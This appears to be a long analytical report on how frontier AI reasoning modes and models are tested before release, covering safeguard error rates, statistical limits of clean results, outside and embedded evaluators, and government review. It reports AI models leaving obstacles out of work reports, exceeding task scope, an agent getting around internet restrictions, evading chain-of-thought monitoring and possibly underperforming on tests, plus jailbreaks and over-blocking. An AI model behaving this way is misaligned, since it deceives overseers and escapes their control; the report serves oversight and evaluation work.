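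But OpenAI cancelled only the release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that the company was investigating what had gone wrong and hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. A smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, went ahead at OpenAI's developer conference that week, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models a few days earlier, after an agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. That incident was separate, since the agent ran on a different model, according to Mint.

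Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the replacement it released, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra, which this comparison leaves out. Jain called OpenAI's bar "extremely high" but gave no number, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the model improved and how much the company decided to tolerate.

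thezvi regards even the unchanged behaviour scores as a bad sign. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and the work to get harder, so a model that only matches the old score is losing ground.

### Safeguards against misuse and their errors

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a legitimate one. Companies usually combine several safeguards, and a tester needs to count both kinds of error for each one.

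| Safeguard | How it works | Harmful use it misses | Legitimate use it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline certain requests | Share of harmful test requests it answers, with and without jailbreaks | Share of harmless but similar requests it declines |
| Misuse classifier | A separate program scores requests or answers and stops the dangerous ones | Share of harmful exchanges that score too low to block | Share of ordinary exchanges that score high enough to block |
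| Account monitoring | Software and staff look for patterns across a customer's requests | Share of abusive accounts that nobody catches, and the delay before someone acts | Share of honest customers who lose access or face an investigation |
| Access limits | The company opens risky functions only to people it has checked | Approved users who turn out to be dangerous, or whose accounts thieves take over | Qualified people whom the company rejects or keeps waiting |

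Refusal training is the easiest safeguard to score. xAI puts harmful questions to Grok 4.20, with and without jailbreaks, and counts how many it answers. xAI found that the model refused almost all of them in chat, even with the jailbreaks. The figure depends heavily on the questions, and a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything, so testers also need a matching set of innocent questions on the same subjects, such as a nurse's question about which doses of a drug are fatal.

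A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the company chooses the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold blocks more harmful exchanges but also more legitimate work. Google leaves part of this choice to its business customers. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes content filters with thresholds that customers can set for common kinds of harm, along with filters they can't change.

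Because few requests are dangerous, even a very accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose 100 requests in 10 million are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a thousand blocked requests is dangerous. A company can send the blocked requests to a slower, more careful check, which costs money, or it can raise the threshold for blocking, which lets more dangerous requests through.

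The safeguards on GPT-6.2 hindered legitimate users, including people who fix security flaws. In an OpenAI test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI tightened its default restrictions. It acknowledged that this limits some legitimate research into vulnerabilities, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work.

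Account monitoring can catch misuse that isn't visible in a single exchange, such as a customer asking fifty innocent-looking questions that together describe a weapon. It usually works after the fact, so its speed matters as much as its accuracy. In the 20 September incident, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That system was monitoring an agent, but a customer could also do a lot between an alert and a suspension.

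Access limits let a company keep strict safeguards for most people and loosen them for a few. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group, which it would continue to monitor. These limits are the hardest safeguard to evaluate before release because a company may not learn for years that it approved the wrong person, whereas it can test a classifier on thousands of prompts in an afternoon.

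Each safeguard also needs to be tested for both coverage, which is whether it responds across the full range of dangerous subjects, and robustness, which is whether it still responds when someone is trying to get around it. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which is a whole model rather than a mode, lists separate chapters on "coverage evaluations" and "adversarial robustness" in its contents. A classifier might stop every plain question about one class of toxin but miss another class altogether, and red teamers who attacked only the first class would not find the gap.

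Several imperfect safeguards can work well together if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, only 0.1% get past all three, but if the same disguises fool every layer, 10% still get through. The real rate is probably somewhere in between, since companies often train a model and its classifiers on similar examples. Testers have to attack all the layers together to measure it, because multiplying the separate miss rates assumes that the failures are independent.

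### Anthropic's hold until its classifiers improve

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in his essay that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause applied to whole models rather than reasoning modes.

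A classifier that met the standard for an earlier model can fall short for a new one, even if it performs just as well. If the new model makes each successful misuse ten times as harmful, the classifier's miss rate for harmful requests has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the expected harm the same. If people also try to misuse the new model more often, the miss rate has to be lower still.

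In the same passage, Amodei describes limiting the use of a frontier model inside Anthropic while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Misuse classifiers matter most when outsiders can use a model, but a model that exceeds its instructions can do damage on its developer's own computers. Anthropic's delay to training its next model is also separate from the hold on releases, although Johnson combines the two in the opening paragraphs.

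It is hard to judge how much the hold affected Anthropic because Amodei, in the quoted passage, names no model, gives no error rate and sets no date for lifting it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November and concludes that "What sells this quarter arrived on schedule." Those releases are consistent with Amodei's statement that the pause had pushed back "some model launches". But without the names of the delayed models or the standard the classifiers failed, nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim. The statement is still a rare public admission that a company's safeguards, not just its model's capabilities, were holding up a release.

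### What a clean test result proves

A safeguard that stops all 300 harmful requests in a test may still fail on others. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. When *n* is large, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 requests, the bound is about 1%.

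If a safeguard is tested 300 times without a failure, the results are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the upper bound is 0.1%. Testers would need three million trials without a failure to lower it to one in a million. If the safeguard fails once in 300 trials, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Even if only 0.1% of attempts succeed, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. This is one reason to combine a classifier with account monitoring, which may detect the attacker long before the thousandth attempt.

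The calculation also depends on two assumptions that rarely hold. One is that the attempts are independent. Testers often build a large set of prompts by combining a few jailbreaks with many topics. Ten jailbreaks used on thirty topics each produce 300 prompts, but perhaps only ten distinct attacks. The upper bound is then about 26%, the same as for Deep Think's ten failed attempts at a hard hacking challenge.

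The other assumption is that the attacks in the test resemble the attacks after release. Real attackers see what the system refuses, change their approach, and tell each other what works. Once one of them finds a method that succeeds reliably, the safeguards will fail close to 100% of the time for anyone who uses it, however low the average failure rate was in testing. The 3/*n* bound applies only to the kinds of prompts testers chose, and attackers can choose others.

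A fixed set of prompts is only a minimum test of safeguards, because it can't adapt when the model refuses. xAI's jailbreak test for Grok 4.20 uses single-turn templates. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists static tests and, separately, multi-turn tests in which an attacker can respond to a refusal. For a skilled red team with time to adapt, a percentage is less informative than how many hours the team needed to find a method that worked, how widely it worked, and how much harm it allowed. Even a result such as "six experts found nothing in 200 hours" is limited evidence, because thousands of people will start trying on the day of release.

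### Retesting after a fix

When testers find a weakness, the company changes the model, the classifier or the threshold. The earlier results then describe the old system, and strictly speaking, no tests have been run on the new one.

After a flaw in the safeguards is fixed, testers need new prompts that the people making the fix have never seen. The company probably used the prompts that exposed the flaw, or others like them, to make the fix, so a clean result on those may mean only that the system has learned those examples. Testers also need to repeat the test on legitimate requests, because the quickest fix is to block more requests of every kind.

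After early tests showed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, the company adjusted the boundary between the high-risk requests the models should answer and those they should refuse. thezvi judges that this partly mitigated the problem. A company that retested only harmful requests after such a change would see the improvement but miss any legitimate requests that the models now wrongly refuse.

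A fix for misuse can worsen the model's behaviour, and vice versa. GPT-6.1 Astra got better at persisting but worse at staying within scope. If OpenAI had tested only for laziness, the model would have looked like a clear improvement. A company that retrains a model to correct one fault has to test for the others again, including those the model had already been cleared of.

Repeated retesting can make a faulty version look safe by chance. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a company makes ten versions with this failure rate and tests each in the same way, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show no failures. The company could release that version, sincerely believing that it had fixed the problem. A final test on fresh prompts that are not used to choose between versions guards against this.

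Outside tests can go out of date in the same way. xAI gave outside testers an early version of the Grok 4.20 checkpoint, so any later change to the safeguards would call for a retest.

### What a reasoning mode adds to the work

An agent is more likely to exceed its authorisation at least once on a long task than on a short one. If it does so on 0.1% of steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation is about 1% over ten steps and 39% over 500. Real steps aren't independent, but the risk still rises with the number of steps. A mode that tries many approaches to a hard problem is also more likely to come across one that the user would have forbidden. Testing scope only on short tasks can therefore make a mode look much safer than it will be on the long tasks that people buy it for.

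The extra reasoning also makes monitoring harder. If a monitor wrongly flags one passage in 10,000 and the model writes ten passages per answer, about 0.1% of answers trigger a false alarm. If a mode runs 32 lines of thought with 100 passages each, that rises to about 27%. The company then has to either make the monitor less sensitive, and so miss more real problems, or run a second check on over a quarter of all answers. A classifier that worked well on the base model may therefore need a new threshold for the mode, which would have to be tested.

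OpenAI monitored all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use outside the company for misbehaviour, at what it called "significant compute cost". The model's reasoning may also be getting less informative. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests. He thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

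The company also has to decide what the misuse classifier checks. Deep Think combines several lines of reasoning into one answer, and the user sees only that answer. If the classifier checks every line, it may block a harmless answer because the reasoning briefly included a dangerous idea that was then dropped. If it checks only the answer, it misses harmful work in the reasoning that never reaches the user. That may not matter in a chat, but it matters a great deal when the mode can run code or use the web, because it may already have acted by the time the classifier checks the answer.

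## Outside testers and governments before release

A company that tests its own reasoning mode chooses the questions, sets the thinking budget and decides when the results are good enough. It also loses sales every week the mode stays off the market. Outsiders can find problems that the company has missed or has a reason to play down, but their findings depend on the access the company gives them.

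### Four kinds of outsider

Suppose a reasoning mode has learned to leave failed checks out of its reports on programming work.

A trusted tester might come across this by accident. Trusted testers use the mode for their own work, so they try things no test designer would have thought of, and they tell the company how it went. But they usually aren't looking for dangers, and one false report among a hundred good ones looks like an ordinary mistake.

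An external evaluator can measure the fault, for example by giving the mode 500 tasks in which a check always fails and counting how often it mentions the failure. The evaluator may also know more than the company about a specialised subject, such as hacking. But the count applies only to those 500 tasks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research doubts that evaluators can learn much from such results about behaviour outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary more for several agents working together, as in some reasoning modes, than for a single model.

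An embedded evaluator works inside the company and examines its training records, monitoring logs and internal tests, which can reveal things that testing a finished model cannot. It might discover, for example, that the mode picked up the habit because graders gave higher marks to reports without failures. METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, did work of this kind at Anthropic in 2026. It reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

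A government body can test a model against secret knowledge, such as software flaws that only its intelligence agencies know about. It can also warn hospitals or banks before release. But it may have to keep its findings secret, in which case the public can't check them.

Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers used to be brought in too late. They often got the final checkpoint shortly before release, when a dangerous model could already have done damage inside the company. Testing that checkpoint also reveals little about whether the company's monitors work. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument, since the attack happened before a final checkpoint existed. Deciding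 whether subscribers should get a mode is a narrower question, and someone still has to test the finished product to answer it.

### What makes an outside test worth having

An outside team spends its first days connecting its software to the model and working out which failures come from broken tests. If setup takes four days, a team with five days has one left for testing, and a team with ten has six. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and expected that trying harder to elicit the models' abilities would have produced higher scores. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

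Testers also need to know which version they have. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors of o3 both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Having both is better than having either alone, because testers can find problems in an early checkpoint while there is still time to fix them, then use the launch candidate to check whether the fixes worked. For a reasoning mode, testers need the complete system, including the software that runs several lines of thought and chooses between them.

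The thinking budget can limit a test just as much. A tester with an ordinary subscription gets the subscriber's budget and daily allowance. If the allowance is 20 requests a day, a test with 500 tasks takes 25 days, or 250 days with ten attempts at each task. OpenAI notes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. A chat window is poorly suited to testing a mode that people will use with tools for hours.

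Like the company's own testers, an outside evaluator needs both the finished product and a version with the safeguards off. If the mode answers 2% of questions about dangerous biology, an evaluator with only the finished product can't tell whether the mode is unable to answer the rest or is refusing to.

Internal data helps outside testers explain a model's score. With the raw chain of thought, they can see whether the model failed because it didn't know the answer or because it noticed the test and deliberately underperformed, provided it wrote this down. They also need the company's own results so they don't spend much of their time repeating the same tests.

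Outside testers' right to publish determines what the public learns from their work. If ten teams test a mode and the company blocks publication by the three that find serious problems, the public sees seven favorable reports and no sign that any are missing. The company also usually decides who gets access next time, which gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism. NPR describes the relationship as lopsided and open to conflicts of interest because there are no uniform rules for it.

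### Google's outside tests and the double-blind pilot

Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which is a whole model rather than a mode, has a general section on independent external testing and separate ones for CBRN, cyber and manipulation. Judging by the page numbers in the contents list, each takes up about one of the report's 217 pages. The chapter on loss-of-control capabilities has no section with that heading. This gap is notable because stealth and situational awareness made up one of the three levels that Google could not rule out Argon approaching, and because a company's own staff may be slow to suspect a model they work with every day.

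Britain's AI Security Institute was also testing Argon in autumn 2026, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. The institute tests both the risks and the strength of the safeguards. Google had already given Argon to vetted cybersecurity experts by then, so this testing overlapped with the first stage of release.

Google has also worked on the problem of outside tests leaking. An evaluator normally runs a test by sending its questions to the company's computers. The company might then train on those questions, deliberately or by accident, and its next model would do well because it had already seen them.

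Training a model on test material can skew its results in either direction, depending on the test. Training on questions about dangerous biology raises the model's score and makes it look more dangerous than it is, which is a fairly safe mistake. Training on the prompts in a refusal test makes it look safer than it is. For example, a model that has learned to refuse every prompt in the evaluator's old set would get a perfect score, even if attackers could still get answers to 10% of new harmful prompts.

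In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a way to keep both the questions and the model secret in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The evaluator puts its test and Google puts its model into a sealed part of a cloud computer. Cryptographic checks let each side verify that the other can't look inside. The evaluator gets the results without seeing the model's weights, and Google never sees the prompts. The partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons.

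Google tried this on a Gemini Flash Lite model, from its smallest and cheapest line. That is a sensible place to start, but the model is much simpler than a reasoning mode that runs many lines of thought, executes code and searches the web. Each outside tool the mode uses is another way the test could leak, but without its tools the mode is weaker than the product. The company would also have to prove that the model being tested is the version it intends to sell.

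Secrecy also lowers the quality of the test. When Google tested 2.5 Deep Think, staff read transcripts to find failures caused by bugs. In a double-blind test, only the evaluator could do this, and Google couldn't look at a question to find out why a result seemed wrong. Double-blind testing therefore suits a final check with a well-tried set of questions better than exploratory work in which testers and developers have to share their findings.

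### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research has the largest stated commitment, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. It will also examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether any have happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether they would be visible in a model's reasoning.

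METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. It will receive samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and will set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors, but not on its scope. METR proposes in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* to analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training might be hiding evidence of worse problems. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal.

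Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including those for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

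The publication terms are unusually detailed. Apollo will write two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect what readers can judge.

Conversations with staff come under a stricter rule. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, though readers may not learn what OpenAI refused to confirm.

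*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff get access to raw chains of thought and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and pays for computing, but does not pay Transluce or its people. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

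OpenAI can request redactions to Transluce's report, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For a held-back reasoning mode, the restriction on internal models would matter more than the redactions. If evaluators found a serious fault in a mode that OpenAI never released, the committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not publish the finding.

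These four projects are mainly about training and internal use, so they don't replace outside tests of a particular release. A longer follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027, should cover how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model.

#### Whether this is employee-level access

thezvi is glad the pilots are happening and calls the partners credible, but he says they fall well short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may speak to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

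Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's descriptions, which mention discussions with researchers for Apollo and Transluce but not for the other two. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

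OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

OpenAI has good reasons for some of the limits. Its source code and model weights are valuable, and each additional person with access increases the risk of theft. That risk justifies vetting the evaluators and removing trade secrets from their reports. It is a weaker reason for choosing which employees they may talk to, because evaluators most need to hear from people who know about problems that the company hasn't recorded or doesn't want to discuss. Evaluators given a fixed list of documents can check the claims in them but may never learn about problems the documents omit.

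The access is still much deeper than an ordinary external test allows. OpenAI says that, depending on the assessment, it can include source code, training data and monitoring systems. This access also fits the company's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, promising to have an outside auditor or evaluator check their safety controls. But the accord sets no common method or auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can negotiate its own terms.

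### The American process

In 2026, the United States government set up a voluntary process for access to AI models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security 60 days to design it. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

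A developer first asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials, based on how the model performs in a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government may also help choose those partners.

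The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company planned to release the model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could start on 30 January, two months before the public release. The company can run its own tests during the same period, so the process need not delay a release by the full 30 days. Earlier drafts of the order reportedly set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

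The test covers only cyber capabilities. When Google tested 2.5 Deep Think, the new warning was about weapons knowledge, so a similar mode today could raise serious concerns without becoming a covered model. The order has no rule for a new reasoning mode that runs on a model already on sale. Separate agreements could cover some of these gaps. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to early testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

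The White House announced on 3 August that its framework for testing AI models was finished, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It still had not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but the case for keeping the rules of the process secret is less clear.

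In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests, because these centres don't depend on AI companies for money. It also wants the government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order lacks.

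#### Whether the government can block a release

Under the order, the section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A company can decline to take part, or release a model even after the government has raised concerns.

Developers may find it difficult to refuse a government request to wait, even one with no legal force, and those with government contracts will probably think hard before doing so. In June 2026, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models that it had already released, according to AFP. The Pentagon had also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from military contracts. The Indian Express writes that Google is keen to avoid a similar dispute, and quotes the company as being "actively engaged" in the voluntary process for Argon. Argon and the suspended Claude models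 are whole models rather than modes.

Two of the main developers have asked for binding rules. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his November essay, Amodei proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license. Large companies can afford such tests more easily than small competitors, so the proposals may serve the developers' interests as well as safety.

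American decisions also affect testers abroad. Britain's institute depends on voluntary agreements with developers, nearly all of them American. In autumn 2026, there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. The institute wrote in September that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, which is a whole model rather than a reasoning mode. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said he was "very confident" his testers would get the latest models, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't count on any arrangement lasting.

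### How long outsiders get

The periods that evaluators, companies and governments have stated cover very different kinds of work.

| Outside group | What it examines | Stated access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 and o4-mini before release | "Relatively little time" | TechCrunch |
| Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit | The Hugging Face attack, after it happened | Two days on site at first, six in total | Mother Jones |
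| Apollo Research | OpenAI's training, tests and internal use of models | Four months for six people | Apollo Research |
| Transluce | OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Transluce, thezvi |
| US government | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | White House |
| UK AI Security Institute | New models' capabilities, risks and safeguards | Some time before deployment | The Indian Express |

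The figures for the Hugging Face investigation come from *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Three people on site for six days would do 18 person-days of work, while six people over four months would do about 500 if they all worked full time. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

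Apollo's four months are therefore a large improvement, though Apollo has more to examine than one incident. But four months is too long to fit between finishing a mode and launching it unless the company is willing to wait. That is a practical reason to let evaluators in during training, so that they have working software and know where to look by the time the final version is ready. A few weeks may then be enough to check what has changed.

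### Legal duties before release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Because a company can publish on the day of release, the law adds no waiting period. The law also covers substantially modified versions of existing models. A reasoning mode that received further training, as Deep Think did, is more likely to qualify than one that only raises the thinking budget. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, but had not come into force at the end of November 2026.

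Developers can sign a European Union code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to report on the risks and safeguards of their most capable models to the EU's AI Office when they put the models on the market. They also agree to give independent evaluators adequate time and access, with exceptions, such as when a model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. A company that considers its new mode no riskier than the base model could try to use that exception.

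## Deciding to release, limit or hold back a tier

In the United States, the developer decides who gets the mode and on what conditions once the tests are finished.

### Who decides, and at what stage

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group with members from several parts of the company reviews reports on a model's capabilities and recommends what to do. The company's leaders then decide, with oversight from the board of directors, according to an early OpenAI account of its safety practices. Since May 2024, the board has had a Safety and Security Committee that oversees major releases (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that this committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter as chair.

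The leaders who make the decision also answer for sales, so the committee is an important check on them, but its members depend on what staff tell them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him arguing that the companies need a change of culture, not only new rules or laws. Robinson is one dissatisfied former employee, but he knew the evidence behind those reports better than most.

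OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. When staff start using the model, the company tests its alignment (whether it does what people intend) and monitors it closely. When customers get it, the company also needs protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

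Two months earlier, OpenAI had proposed a further check during training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the run, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The guidelines also call for dissents as pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the decision has gone wrong and explain why.

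These guidelines cover only training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so they don't settle who should approve a product. They are still relevant to a mode like Deep Think, which had its own extra reinforcement learning. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the list of approvers, so that the power to stop a run isn't limited to one level of management.

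*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was also revising its main rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, after Astra neared a critical cyber threshold. A company should revise its rules when it learns something, but if it does so while a model is close to a threshold, outsiders need both versions to see whether the model met the old standard or the company lowered it.

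At Google, the Responsibility and Safety Council made the decision on 2.5 Deep Think. Such decisions draw on evidence from specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Sahara (2026) reports in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that these specialists, about 90 people, would leave DeepMind in September 2026 for the unit that handles public policy and government relations. The move could make them more independent of the people who build the models, but it could also put them under managers whose job is to keep governments happy with Google. Its effect can be judged by whether they can still delay a launch.

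Google and Anthropic both require stronger safeguards for more dangerous systems, and both have added them when in doubt. Google did so for the 2.5 Deep Think mode, and Anthropic for Claude Opus 4, a whole model. At both companies, the final step is a judgment that outsiders can't reproduce. Google publishes the capability levels that trigger a safety case, but a responsible body then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. When Anthropic held back whole models in November 2026, it gave no figure for the standard its classifiers had failed to meet.

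### What a safety case has to establish

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to the context in which a company deploys the system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts as deployment both releasing a system to certain users and applying it to certain real tasks. A company might therefore have a good safety case for giving a mode to forty hospital security teams but none for giving it to the public.

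Suppose a company wants to argue that opening a reasoning mode to subscribers won't significantly help anyone build a biological weapon. It could argue that the mode isn't capable enough, but it needs tests in which the mode, with its full thinking budget and the safeguards off, still leaves gaps that a beginner couldn't fill. If the mode might be capable enough, the company has to argue that its safeguards would stop an attacker from getting that help, and show red-team results on the finished product. If the safeguards let some help through, the company can still argue that it knows who the users are and would notice misuse quickly, but this works only for a small group of users.

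Google couldn't show that 2.5 Deep Think's capabilities were limited enough to release it without safeguards, so it had to rely on them. A hold gives a company time to finish testing or fix flaws in its safeguards. If it has done both and still can't make a convincing case for safety, more time won't help, and it has to limit access or cancel the release.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. A developer that adds a mode to a model may have to redo much of its safety case, including parts that nobody expected to change, whereas an aircraft maker can keep using its analysis of an engine for years.

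A safety case that addresses every failure its writers can think of can still miss others, because it doesn't show that their list is complete. thezvi worries about relying on such lists, and doubts that all of OpenAI's listed practices together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### The options

Pre-release tests should inform both whether to release a mode and under what conditions. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) treats them this way, and classes control over who gets access as a separate safeguard alongside monitoring. A company with a finished mode can therefore release it, limit access to it or hold it back.

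A company can release the base model and the mode together, so that customers and the people who defend computer systems benefit at once. This is reasonable when the base model's review covered the mode's thinking budget. But the company can only partly undo a release. If the mode runs on the company's own computers, the company can switch it off within minutes, but it can't take back instructions the mode has already given.

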